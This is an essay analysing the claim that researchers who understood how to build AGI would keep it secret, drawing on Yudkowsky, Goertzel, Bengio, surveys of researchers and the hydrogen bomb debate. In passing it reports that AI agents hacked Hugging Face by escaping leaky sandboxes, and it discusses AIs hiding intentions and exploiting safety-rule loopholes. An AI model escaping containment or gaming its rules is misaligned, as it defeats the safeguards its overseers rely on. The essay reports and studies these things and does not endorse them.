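# Whether researchers who understood how to build AGI would keep it to themselves

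## The claim and the steps it depends on

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. Several companies are trying to build one. Their researchers come from a field with a strong habit of publishing, but some people think that anyone who really understood how to build AGI would also see how dangerous it was, and would keep quiet and reflect instead of publishing the discovery.

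If the claim is true, the people able to make the field's most dangerous discovery are also the least willing to share it, and their reluctance partly limits its spread. Otherwise, only other things, such as law, company rules or the difficulty of the engineering, can slow it.

The discovery in question is the foundations of AGI, meaning the knowledge that would let a capable team build AGI if it also had the necessary computers, data and engineering. Work toward this discovery is capabilities research, which makes AI systems able to do more. Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue what their makers, or humanity, intend. Progress in one does not necessarily bring progress in the other. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, calls it an indisputable fact that nobody currently knows how to make an AGI behave morally,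 or even as intended. So a person could know how to build AGI without knowing how to make it safe.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) supplied the usual term for knowledge of this sort. An information hazard is a risk arising from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. A data hazard lies in specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard can arise without specifics, since a well-prepared developer who has only the idea of a nuclear fission bomb may be able to work out the rest. Pointing to a potent idea that is already public creates an attention hazard. Even showing that something is possible helps anyone who wants to copy it. The foundations of AGI would be at least an idea hazard, which is why a researcher who feared them might say nothing at all instead of publishing with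 the details left out.

### Where the claim comes from

The claim has no canonical source and circulates in parts. The closest published match to its first premise is a post on LessWrong, a forum where many people who worry about AI risk write. In *Please stop publishing ideas/insights/research about AI*, Leake (2024) urged readers to stop publishing such work, and also proposed that the forum teach rationality skills, roughly the skills of forming true beliefs and making good decisions. These skills could help someone work out how to build a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, but Leake thought they were more likely to help that person realize first that building one is a bad idea.

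That premise is narrower than the claim. Leake attributes both discoveries, how to build a superintelligence and that building one is dangerous, to the same underlying skill, and guesses at the order in which they come. Leake does not say that knowing how to build one is enough to reveal the danger. A researcher who found the method another way, such as by running many experiments, might get no warning. Leake also gives no evidence for the order, but does try to explain why some people build anyway, suggesting that OpenAI employees have probably talked themselves out of thinking hard about the consequences of their work. Perhaps some have. But if anyone who keeps building is assumed not to have thought hard, no builder could be a counterexample, and nobody could test the premise.

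Other writers start after the discovery has been made. Futurism's *Should Evil AI Research Be Published?* asked five experts whether they would publish if they had figured out how to build AGI but found it evil or fit only for malicious purposes. A LessWrong thread, *What should an Einstein-like figure in machine learning do?*, imagines an unknown researcher with a few tricks that train neural networks ten thousand times faster than anyone else can. "Publishing seems out of the question," the questioner writes, because it would probably put AGI within reach of a large project. Both puzzles ask what a researcher who already knows about the danger should do next, and leave open whether the discovery itself would have revealed that danger.

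### The four steps

Taken apart, the claim is a chain of four assertions:

1. Whoever understands how to build AGI also understands its danger.
2. Seeing the danger makes that person hold back.
3. Holding back takes the form of silence.
4. Enough finders do this, for long enough, to change what happens.

If understanding how to build AGI does not reveal the danger, a researcher who has that understanding could publish it in good conscience. AGI could also arrive without anyone understanding it. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Above-Average AI Scientists*, judged most of the AGI researchers he had met to be harmless individually but dangerous collectively, because they can share their partial successes and "accumulate hacks as a community." He noted that natural selection produced human intelligence blindly, by keeping and compounding whatever worked. An AGI that came about this way would have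 many contributors, none of whom had the insight that is supposed to make them cautious.

The link from seeing the danger to holding back is harder to pin down, because "seeing" is vague. Two days after that essay, Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published an account of his own change of mind, *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*. By 2001 he had noticed the problem of making an AI friendly to people, but he carried on. In late 2002 an insight into optimization let him see what the AI designs he had proposed in 1997 would have done, and he knew that he had to stop. This comes close to a first-person account of the first half of the claim, though he had understood why his own plans for AGI would have ended badly, not how to build it.

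By his account, the possibility of failure became emotionally real to him between 2001 and 2002, though he could already have stated the problem in 2001. If "seeing the danger" means only the kind of seeing that makes people stop, then it leads to restraint by definition, and the only doubt is whether understanding AGI produces that kind of seeing. Current statements from the industry contain the same ambiguity. Curi, Mills and Fried (2026), in *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*, highlighted the remark that racing ahead at all costs "seems absurd once one internalizes the seriousness of the stakes." OpenAI was still in the race at the time, which could mean either that its leaders had not internalized the stakes or that they had and it was not enough to make them stop.

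Individual researchers divide in the same way. Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic in September 2026 and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. He had spent three years at the two companies working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. A Hungarian report of the resignation, PCGURU's *Már saját alkotói is félnek az AI-tól* (2026), adds that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, publicly agreed and put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years above 10 percent. Hubinger stayed at Anthropic. Because his job is alignment, staying isn't simply a failure of restraint, but it does show that a person can accept the danger without concluding that they should leave.

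Coxon held back and then spoke out as loudly as possible. Restraint allows for this, and researchers have obvious reasons to do it, partly because a silent resignation warns nobody. But a warning can also reveal information. Some people say they label their ideas as scary when they post them, and Leake replies that pointing out which ideas are powerful still directs people to them. How much a warning reveals therefore depends on what the researcher says. "These companies are reckless" gives away little, while "This particular method is frighteningly effective" may give away most of what matters.

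Finally, even if one finder behaves as the claim predicts, AGI could still arrive on schedule because somebody else makes the same discovery and publishes it. This last step is hard to satisfy. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the first three steps holds in four cases out of five. Then about half of all finders stay silent (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51). If five people make the discovery independently, the chance that all five stay silent is about 3.5 percent (0.512 to the fifth power). Real researchers influence one another, so the true figure could be much higher if they share a norm of caution, or lower if one leak convinces the rest that there is nothing left to protect. Leake wants alignment researchers to succeed before capabilities researchers do, and on that view even a temporary delay helps if the alignment researchers make good use of it.

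### Prediction, advice and sign

People put the claim to different uses, and evidence that supports one of them may do nothing for another.

As a prediction, the claim is about how researchers will behave, and we can check it against what people did when they discovered something dangerous. The most obvious example is the physicist Leo Szilard, who tried to keep fission research out of the journals in 1939.

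Read as advice, the claim is that researchers who understood how to build AGI ought to keep it to themselves. In a conversation with the AI researcher Richard Ngo in late 2021, Yudkowsky said that he had specific ideas about how to get to AGI by some route other than making existing networks larger, but he declined to give them. He told Ngo that saying a true theory of AGI capabilities aloud would be "a disservice to Earth", while a false one could not support a sound argument. By then, MIRI had followed a policy of keeping most of its research private since 2018. Such advice can be sound even if the prediction is false, and it is needed most in that case, because nobody has to urge researchers to do what their own understanding would make them do anyway. Leake's post both predicts and advises, but the prediction weakens the need for the advice. The more reliably good thinking leads people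 to caution before it leads them to a method, the less a forum of good thinkers needs to be told to stop publishing.

The claim does not justify treating a researcher's silence as a sign of understanding. Even if everyone who understood AGI stayed silent, most silent people would be silent because they had nothing to say. Ngo and Yudkowsky ran into a practical form of this problem when Ngo could not assess ideas that Yudkowsky would not describe. In 2008, a commenter on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* ridiculed the notion that only "some great force of self-restraint" kept Yudkowsky and his colleagues from writing code.

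The advice to keep quiet can also backfire if silence is a sign that a researcher knows something. Bostrom points out that a rival who notices someone hiding an idea has reason to think it valuable and to work harder to find it. To the extent that outsiders can read a researcher's silence correctly, they can use it to decide where to look.

### Withholding and restraint

The phrase "keeping it to themselves" conflates two choices, withholding and restraint. Researchers withhold a finding when they don't make it public, whether or not they use it. They exercise restraint when they don't build or use something they could, whether or not they talk about it. The older phrase "forbidden knowledge" also conflates the two. Hagendorff (2019), in *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning*, applies it to knowledge that people consider too dangerous "to be produced or shared."

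The laboratories now argue about withholding and restraint separately. The commentator Michael Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays a November 2026 Axios story, based on more than two dozen sources, reporting that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe the companies can safely release their most capable internal models. The debate is partly about keeping future models for internal use only, which would be withholding, and partly about whether to train new ones at all, which would be restraint.

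| | Publishes | Does not publish |
|---|---|---|
| **Builds** | The Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence made Grover, a generator of fake news, and let the public use it. | A laboratory trains a stronger model and keeps it for its own staff. |
| **Does not build** | Coxon stopped training models and warned the public. | Yudkowsky gave up his early AGI plans and keeps his later ideas about AGI to himself. |

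Coxon fits the lower left cell imperfectly because what Coxon published was a warning, not a method. A researcher who published a method for building AGI but declined to use it would fit better, though it is hard to see why anyone afraid of the method would publish it.

According to the claim, people who understand AGI will end up in the lower right cell. But fear of a technology can just as well lead to the cell above it. *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* imagines the leaders of an AGI project telling the US president that their technology is unprecedentedly dangerous and asking for help keeping it out of Chinese hands. They use the danger to argue for secrecy, and they continue the project. The researcher in the Einstein-like figure puzzle faces a similar choice between doing nothing, in the hope that the main players don't find the same tricks, and covertly helping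 OpenAI gain enough of a lead to take its time over safety. Only the first option is restraint, though both keep the discovery out of the journals and would look alike from outside.

Researchers can withhold or publish a finding in part. One respondent in the same thread reports having a more modest discovery, a set of tricks for fast training. Engineers at the big technology companies did not want the tricks, so the respondent used them to build a device that tracks how much people eat. If this counts as restraint, it applied only to AGI, since the respondent made full use of the finding elsewhere. Hagendorff lists eight grades of availability for published work: an idea, a concept paper, pseudocode, a detailed paper, training data, trained models, source code and a ready-made product. Each further grade lowers the skill an imitator needs. A researcher who stops at the concept paper has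 withheld a great deal by the standards of the field, but for the foundations of AGI even that may reveal too much, because a strong team that knew which idea worked could probably supply the rest.

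## Whether knowing how to build AGI shows a researcher the danger

The claim's first step is that whoever understands how to build AGI also understands its danger. This treats three kinds of knowledge as one: how to make the system work, how it will behave once it exists, and how much is at stake if it behaves badly or the wrong people control it. Someone who has the foundations of AGI has, by definition, only the first kind, so the step holds only if having that knowledge also gives a researcher the other two.

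Knowing how to build AGI would probably show a researcher some of the danger. Someone who had worked out how to build a machine that outthinks people would almost certainly realise that it would be powerful, and could see that somebody might abuse it without having a theory of how it would behave. Bengio argues that even if researchers knew how to control a superintelligence, the world has no institutions that would stop a person, a company or a government from using it to dominate everyone else. Loss of control is harder to foresee than misuse because it depends on what the system would do.

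### Building without predicting

To build a modern AI model, engineers choose the structure of a neural network, the data to train it on and a measure of its error. A training program then adjusts the network's numbers, of which a large model has many billions, in small steps that lower the error. Engineers do not write the rules that the model follows. They can watch the error fall and learn from experience which changes make it fall faster without knowing what the numbers have come to represent. Two networks can also reach the same error on the training data and still behave differently in a situation that the data did not cover.

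Bengio points out that engineers design how an AI system learns and only indirectly how it behaves. The resulting system is so complex and opaque that they struggle to rule out hidden intentions or deception. Before the release of ChatGPT, he writes, most AI researchers, himself included, thought abilities like ChatGPT's were decades away. Few people knew more than Bengio about making neural networks work, yet he didn't foresee how capable they would soon become. He also thinks nobody can rule out that adding some trick to current methods would produce AGI. Whoever found the trick might know no more about how the resulting system would behave than today's engineers know about theirs.

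This ignorance can reassure a researcher as easily as it can warn one. Bengio roughly takes it as a warning, because the possible loss is so large that the burden of proof falls on those who say there is nothing to worry about. But a researcher has to accept that burden before the argument has any effect. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky recalls telling other would-be builders how small a target they had to hit, and hearing in reply that he couldn't be sure they would miss. He had once argued in much the same way, and later decided that only his ignorance of the rules had let him do it.

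### What a theory of intelligence might show

All this applies to people who reach AGI by trial and error. A real theory of intelligence might be different, because it would explain why a system achieves what it does, which should help predict what the system would do next. In *My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008), Yudkowsky wrote that people can usually reconfigure what they really understand into almost any shape, whereas someone who doesn't understand flight thinks a flying machine needs feathers.

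Yudkowsky's own change of mind is the best evidence for this view. In 2000 he visited Webmind, a New York company that was trying to build AGI, to persuade its staff to stop or at least to think hard about safety. In *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong* (2025), Webmind's founder, Ben Goertzel, recalls that during the visit Yudkowsky also showed him Flare, a programming language he was developing specifically to create AGI. Soon afterwards, Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* described the design features that a benevolent AI would need. At that stage he treated benevolence as a precaution. He was not sure that a superintelligence could turn everything within its reach into paperclips, and when people challenged his strategy, he found new justifications for the same plan.

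By Yudkowsky's account, a science-fiction story he was trying to write finally changed his mind. A reader, Emil Gilliam, had already remarked that Yudkowsky's picture of AI looked a lot like his picture of human intelligence. Yudkowsky had replied that a completely alien mind would probably be too difficult for people to build. The story involved a physical effect that forced certain outcomes with no mind behind it. Until then he had thought of human intelligence and natural selection as opposites. With this third example, he saw that each narrows the future to a small part of what is possible. He called anything that does this an optimization process.

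Written as a formula, an AI of this kind chooses the action *a* that maximizes

Σ P(o | a) · U(o),

where the sum runs over all outcomes *o*, P(o | a) is the probability of an outcome given the action, and U(o) is the score that the AI's utility function gives that outcome. Better predictions and a better search over actions make the AI more capable. Neither requires any change to U, so the same improvements serve a harmless goal and a lethal one equally well. When Yudkowsky looked back at his 1997 design in this light, he concluded that it would have converted everything it could reach into generic tools, such as computers with no programs to run.

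He did learn from theory how a design would behave, but not how to build AGI, so the episode doesn't settle whether knowing how to build AGI would also show a researcher how it would behave. He was also recalling events from six years earlier, and he warned that he was unsure of their order and even of the year. A commenter who remembered the period thought that most of the change had happened about a year earlier. If so, the story and the idea it prompted may deserve less credit for that change.

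Readers of the essay also reacted to the idea differently. One could not see why it was a big deal, and guessed that this came from always having thought about AI in terms of equations and algorithms. Another, Roko, objected that many minds do not maximize utility, and had seen no evidence that minds able to modify themselves would start to. If Roko was right, the theory shows the danger of one kind of machine, and someone might build a different kind.

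The formula predicts what an AI will do if one knows U, but engineers using modern training methods do not write a U into the network, and they have no reliable way to find one in it after training. A researcher with a good theory and a trained network would therefore know that the network's goal matters enormously, but not what it is.

Full understanding might also reduce the danger. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A commenter on Goertzel's reply noted that the book's thesis covers superintelligence built with "anything remotely like current technologies", meaning systems that engineers grow instead of crafting. On that view, much of the danger comes from building without understanding, so a researcher who understood AGI well enough to choose its goals deliberately would have removed a large part of it. Misuse would remain, as would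 the risk that less careful people would copy only part of the method. Still, the argument that understanding leads to fear seems strongest for a researcher who understands a good deal but not everything.

### Goertzel's objection

Goertzel is a difficult case for the claim because he has spent decades on theories of AGI and knows Yudkowsky's arguments well. In the early 2000s he led research at Yudkowsky's organization, the Singularity Institute, later renamed MIRI. He and Yudkowsky never resolved their disagreement.

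In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (2010), Goertzel complained that he could not find a clear statement of the case for doom and had to assemble one himself. In his version, an advanced AGI built without a provably friendly design will probably improve itself very quickly to a superhuman level. It will then probably be one of the vast majority of possible minds that do not share humanity's complex and fragile values, and such a mind would not keep people around. Goertzel agreed that the conclusion follows from the premises, but he rejected the premises.

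Goertzel mainly objects to the idea of drawing a mind from the space of all possible minds. He grants that a mind picked at random would almost certainly not care about people, but says developers will instead start from some version of human values and give the system the initial purpose of serving at least some humans. He also argues that intelligence is more than optimization. In his view it comes with embodied and social experience, and in practice certain kinds of minds develop certain kinds of values. His example is that mammals are generally more intelligent than reptiles and also more compassionate. He adds that developers can already influence the behaviour of language models through training.

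The point about random minds is a good one, since the share of possible minds that are dangerous is little evidence about the minds engineers will produce. The argument from mammals is weaker. A commenter on the 2010 post observed that social animals may need empathy to evolve at all, which is no reason to expect it in an engineered machine. The success of training shows that developers can shape behaviour they can observe, but it doesn't address Bengio's worry about hidden intentions.

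Goertzel concedes that AGI might kill everyone and that, in theory, someone could pair great intelligence with terrible values. He thinks this is unlikely and continues to build an AGI system called Hyperon. He therefore recognizes that the danger is possible, but disagrees with Yudkowsky about how probable it is. Each man's estimate rests on his theory of what intelligence is. If Yudkowsky's theory is correct, Goertzel has misunderstood intelligence, so he isn't a counterexample to the claim that understanding how to build AGI reveals the danger. Goertzel's theory, if correct, implies that a researcher who came to understand AGI would become less afraid of it.

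### The three Turing Award winners

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun are a clearer comparison because their methods are known to work. They shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, for their research on deep learning, the technique behind today's AI. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports researchers' estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe, taken from a list kept by the campaign group PauseAI: 0 percent for LeCun, about 50 percent for Hinton and for the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, and almost 100 percent for Yudkowsky. In November 2026, Bengio was still warning in an interview with CBS News that "we're racing towards huge dangers".

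*AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) describes LeCun as the only one of the three who is not deeply concerned. LeCun does not dispute that AI agents have caused trouble, including when OpenAI agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. He says the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do." He blames the sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain the agents, which he calls leaky and badly designed.

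He gave broader reasons at an event in Seoul that October, according to the Korean outlet iNews24. He said that current AI is not smart enough to control humanity and that, outside mathematics and software, it mostly reproduces knowledge people have already accumulated. He argued that progress comes gradually, in many fields at once, so no AI with superhuman powers will appear overnight. He added that, with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building a jet.

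LeCun's remark about the agents shows where he and Bengio disagree, because Bengio thinks an AI that does what it is asked can be the problem. Developers give an AI a goal and a safety rule, but they can state the rule only approximately, in ordinary language. This works when the AI can easily reach the goal under every reading of the rule. Otherwise, its search for a way to satisfy both favours actions that follow the letter of the rule but violate its spirit, much as lawyers look for loopholes. A more capable AI finds more loopholes. LeCun expects engineers to close them as they appear, while Bengio doubts they would get many attempts against a superintelligence, and knowing how to train a network doesn't settle which of them is right.

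A defender of the claim could say that none of the three men knows how to build AGI, so none of them is a test of it. LeCun himself thinks the field needs an entirely new kind of system, one that understands the physical world. That defence is fair, but it means no living researcher can serve as a test. The timing of Bengio's alarm also suggests that it didn't come from a theoretical discovery. He had understood deep learning for decades, but he took a public stand only after ChatGPT surprised him.

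Some researchers who have worked in AI laboratories have recently given very high estimates of the risk from AI. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) reports that Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the risk of extinction at about 50 percent without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70 percent within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Christiano, too, now sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon. These people know the current systems well, but their estimates assume different conditions and cover different periods. Most of the estimates also came out in the weeks around Coxon's warning, when worried researchers had more reason to speak up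 than calm ones.

### What surveys of researchers have found

Surveys avoid some of that problem by asking people who had not volunteered an opinion. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports the survey that bears most directly on publication. In the autumn of 2019, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues contacted 3,030 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 524 (17 percent) completed at least part of the survey. Of those asked, 59 percent agreed that research institutions should discuss the ethical implications of work before publishing it.

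Respondents also rated their familiarity with AI safety from 0 to 4. The coefficients below give the change in each answer associated with one extra point of familiarity.

| Outcome | Coefficient (standard error) | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| Support for review before publication (−2 to 2) | 0.153 (0.045) | Yes |
| Wanting AI safety to have more priority (−2 to 2) | 0.100 (0.049) | No |
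| Support for sharing research openly (0 to 5) | −0.044 (0.030) | No |

Moving from no familiarity to the highest level was therefore associated with about 0.6 points more support for review. This is the result that most favours the claim, but the effect is modest. Supporting review before publication is also much weaker than supporting withholding a paper, and respondents who knew more about safety were not measurably less supportive of openness. Overall, 84 percent of respondents thought researchers must always share a high-level description of their methods, while only 22 percent said the same of the trained model. For an idea hazard, these priorities are backwards, because the high-level description may be the dangerous part.

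Zhang and colleagues also defined AI safety broadly, as making systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at following their operators' intentions, so a respondent could be very familiar with it without ever having thought about extinction. The people who replied had lower h-indexes, a measure of how much a researcher publishes and how often others cite that work, than those who did not. If the most prominent researchers have the deepest understanding, the survey included too few of them.

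Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, came closer to testing step 1 by measuring knowledge of machine learning separately from knowledge of safety. Field emailed 1,090 people and got 111 responses, mostly from academics. Many respondents did not know the basic vocabulary of AI safety. 63 percent had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with very different goals to pursue the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. Those who knew the term better were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity with the term accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in the answers.

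The most concerned participants, however, knew a little less about technical machine learning topics such as Markov random fields, a type of statistical model. If knowing how to make AI work revealed the danger, one would expect them to know more. But I would not put much weight on the difference, because only about ten respondents were safety researchers, and most of those came from the fellowship programme that funded the study.

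The largest survey, in which Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, is now mainly of historical interest. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) quotes their question about the probability that future AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The 1,321 respondents to that question gave a median answer of 5 percent, but a minority gave much higher figures, which raised the mean to 16.2 percent. Between 37.8 and 51.4 percent of researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance of an outcome that bad, according to *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025). *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) put the same question to 241 language models and still had to use the 2023 answers as its human benchmark.

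Opinion has probably moved since then. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported on a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. But researchers can become more worried by watching what their systems do, without getting any closer to a theory of them.

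### Why the correlation proves little

Field suggests that some scepticism about AI risk comes from not knowing the safety literature, and *The Economics of p(doom)* repeats the finding as a partial explanation of why experts disagree. But worry can also lead people to the literature. Suppose that 20 of 100 new machine-learning students are worried about AI, and that half of the worried students go on to study safety while only a tenth of the others do. Then 10 of the 18 safety students are worried, or about 56 percent, compared with 12 percent of everyone else, though nobody has changed their mind.

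Such sorting can be strong. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, audience members' estimates averaged 50.5 percent on a slightly modified version of the 2023 question, about three times the researchers' average. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes the gap partly to who chose to attend.

AI builders are also a self-selected group. People who are hopeful about AI are more likely to choose to build it, although some founders of leading laboratories were worried about it. Some builders who become worried leave, as Coxon did, which makes the remaining group look calmer. So even if understanding AI did frighten people, a survey of those still building it might miss the effect. Yudkowsky also writes in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* that AGI researchers lost status by saying "I'm not ready to write code", which gave them a reason not to look too closely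 at what their code might do.

An experiment can avoid this sorting by assigning people at random, and Field included a small one. Participants read one of four short texts. Three warned about AI or other powerful technologies, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI that did not mention existential risk. Participants' views barely moved, and the differences between the texts were not statistically significant. But only 87 people got that far, about 22 per text, and the reading took less than five minutes. The result counts against the idea that briefly reading the arguments is enough to alarm an expert, but it is little evidence of what years of work on the foundations of AGI would do.

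Field's data give one reason to think that discovering how to build AGI would change a researcher's mind. Before the reading, 42 percent of respondents agreed that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about, and only 27 percent thought that existing machine-learning methods could produce it. Someone who had just found a method that works could no longer dismiss the danger as remote. However, 35 percent agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly. A researcher could keep that belief until the system was running, because it concerns how the system will behave.

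## Why seeing the danger can lead a researcher to build faster

If a technology is dangerous enough to frighten a researcher, it is usually also powerful enough that the researcher would not want a rival to get it first. The claim's second step, that people who see the danger hold back, does not account for this. Leo Szilard wanted physicists to keep quiet about fission, but he also helped start the American atomic bomb project because he feared a German one.

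A simple calculation shows how fear can favour building. Let *q* be the chance that somebody else builds AGI if this researcher doesn't. Let *d* be the chance of disaster if somebody else builds it, and *m* the chance of disaster if the researcher does. Someone who cares only about avoiding disaster, and who would certainly finish first, should build when

m < q · d.

If q is 0.9, d is 0.5 and m is 0.3, holding back leaves a 45 percent chance of disaster and building leaves 30 percent. If AGI is twice as dangerous no matter who builds it, the figures become 90 and 60 percent, and building still looks better. So a researcher who believes AGI is dangerous would hold back only if they also think that others probably won't build it, or would build it about as safely.

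The calculation leaves out time and treats q and d as fixed. But a researcher who starts building may bring forward the arrival of AGI and provoke rivals to hurry, which raises both q and d.

### Motives for building

Fear of a worse builder makes d look high. The physicist John Wheeler was on sabbatical in Europe when the US Atomic Energy Commission asked him to work on the hydrogen bomb. He didn't want to, and put off deciding. *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989), a history of the scientists' debate over the bomb, describes a breakfast in Copenhagen where Niels Bohr asked Wheeler whether he imagined that Europe would be free of Soviet control without the atomic bomb. Wheeler left for Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory.

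Researchers who are confident in their own judgement tend to see m as low. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam, who worked on the same bomb, thought it was safer with scientists than with "demagogues or jingoists" or politicians who did not understand the technology. Yudkowsky had a version of this motive in 2001, when he still planned to build a friendly AI himself. Understanding strengthens this motive, which is a problem for the claim. A researcher who really knows more than the competition has some reason to expect a better result, at least if that knowledge covers how the system will behave.

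A researcher who thinks someone else will build it anyway will put q close to 1. Edward Teller, the hydrogen bomb's most persistent advocate, wrote to Enrico Fermi in October 1945 that if the weapon was possible, "it is out of our powers to prevent it", and that scientists could only delay it by some years. Ulam thought it was conceited to assume that something can't be done at all if you won't work on it. When Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023, he told The New York Times that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that somebody else would have done it if he hadn't.

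Hinton was probably right that someone else would have done his work if he hadn't, since other people were working on neural networks. But the excuse works only if a delay is worthless. If ten teams could each build AGI, and each builds it because the other nine will, every team can truthfully say that its own restraint would have changed little, even though they could have changed a great deal by holding back together.

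Some researchers build because they find the problem beautiful, a motive unrelated to reducing the danger. *The Doomsday Invention*, Raffi Khatchadourian's 2015 New Yorker profile of Nick Bostrom, describes Hinton telling Bostrom that political systems would use AI to terrorize people. When Bostrom asked why he was then doing the research, Hinton said he could give the usual arguments, but that in truth the prospect of discovery was "too sweet", adapting a phrase of J. Robert Oppenheimer's.

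Credit and money also pull people towards building, though they have different effects on secrecy. In an open field, somebody who wants credit has to publish, while somebody who wants money may do better by keeping the method secret and selling what it makes. In June 1951, Teller was furious that a new hydrogen bomb design might not get due attention at a meeting in Princeton, and he insisted on presenting it though he was not on the list of speakers. Hinton told the podcaster Steven Bartlett in 2025 that he had gone to Google at 65 because he needed several million dollars to provide for a son with learning difficulties. He was not yet alarmed about extinction, so his example shows only how strong an ordinary need for money can be.

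### The hydrogen bomb reversal

Physicists at the American bomb project understood from the start that a hydrogen bomb would have no natural upper limit, because adding more fuel, which was cheap, would make a bigger explosion. According to Galison and Bernstein, Oppenheimer and Fermi endorsed the weapon during the war, opposed it on moral grounds in late 1945, supported work on it again from early 1947 and turned against it in October 1949. They knew about the danger throughout, so that knowledge alone cannot explain why their opinions changed.

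The last of these reversals followed the first Soviet atomic test, in August 1949. Some officials then demanded a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, known as the "Super". Oppenheimer chaired the committee of scientists that advised the Atomic Energy Commission. On 30 October, this General Advisory Committee (1949) reported that an imaginative and concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years, but none of the eight members present would endorse a high-priority effort.

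Six of them, including Oppenheimer, wanted an unqualified commitment not to develop the Super, which they said might become "a weapon of genocide". They argued that an American programme would not deter the Soviet Union from starting its own, and that the existing stock of atomic bombs would be enough for reprisals if the Soviets used a Super. Fermi and Isidor Rabi called the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light" but made their restraint conditional. They proposed a worldwide pledge not to develop it, and expected existing instruments to detect any test that broke the pledge.

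Although the committee favored restraint, it wanted the government to declassify enough for a public statement that would explain the scale of the destruction but not how to set the bomb off. Its members also still supported other nuclear weapons. They recommended producing more material for atomic bombs and making the bombs available for the battlefield.

At the time, physicists planned to use an atomic bomb to heat deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, until it fused. By late 1950, calculations by Ulam and Fermi indicated that the reaction would die out. The design would also have needed large amounts of tritium, another form of hydrogen, which was very expensive to make. On 9 March 1951, Teller and Ulam proposed using the atomic bomb to compress the fuel to a very high density before it burned. Radiation from the first explosion would carry the energy to the fuel and compress it. Within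 a month Teller had worked out a new type of bomb on paper, and in June Oppenheimer warmly supported it.

*In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer* (Polenberg, 2002) reprints Oppenheimer's testimony at the 1954 hearing that cost him his security clearance. "When you see something that is technically sweet, you go ahead and do it," he said, and you argue about what to do with it only after the technical success. He found it hard to imagine that the committee would have written in the same tone in 1949 if it had known what it knew by early 1951. Later in the hearing, he said that nobody could argue with the 1951 programme because it was technically so sweet.

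The new design changed Oppenheimer's estimate of what the Soviet Union could do as well as making the problem more attractive. His remark alone suggests that elegance overcame conscience, but he also told the hearing that the committee's objection had been "that we did not like the weapon, not that it couldn't be made". If so, a better design should have made the objection more urgent. He explained that with the later technical insight, the committee would have thought it "almost hopeless" to keep the weapon out of enemy hands, and should then have recommended going ahead at full steam.

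Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos during the war, illustrates this second effect. In February 1950 he told the director of Los Alamos that developing the Super was morally wrong and bad for national security. He began to work on it that summer, and he explains in Atomic Archive's *Testimony in the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer* that he mainly hoped to prove such a bomb impossible. Once the new design made it look very likely that the bomb would work, he felt that the United States should have it first, and as soon as possible. He had always said he would support the work if the Russians might build the bomb first.

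Much else had changed by 1951:

- On 31 January 1950 President Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to continue. He learned the next day that Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos, had spied for the Soviet Union.
- On 10 March 1950, partly because of Fuchs, Truman secretly approved preparations for production before anyone knew whether the bomb could work.
- The Korean War began that June, and China entered it in the autumn. Galison and Bernstein say that these events pushed Bethe and other holdouts into agreeing to consult on the project.
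- Fermi and two other members had left Oppenheimer's committee.

Open opposition had begun to disappear before Teller and Ulam had their idea. Oppenheimer testified that after Truman's decision the committee never again questioned whether to build the weapon and advised only on how. So in 1951 he was approving a better way to build a weapon the president had already ordered, which is easier than reversing a decision to abstain.

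His testimony also calls for some caution, because his accusers suspected him of obstructing the hydrogen bomb, which gave him a strong reason to stress how readily he would have supported a good design. According to Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*, he admitted under cross-examination that the statement he signed in 1949 opposed the programme itself, not just a crash version of it. Galison and Bernstein think that historians who relied too heavily on the 1954 transcripts made the two sides look more fixed than they were.

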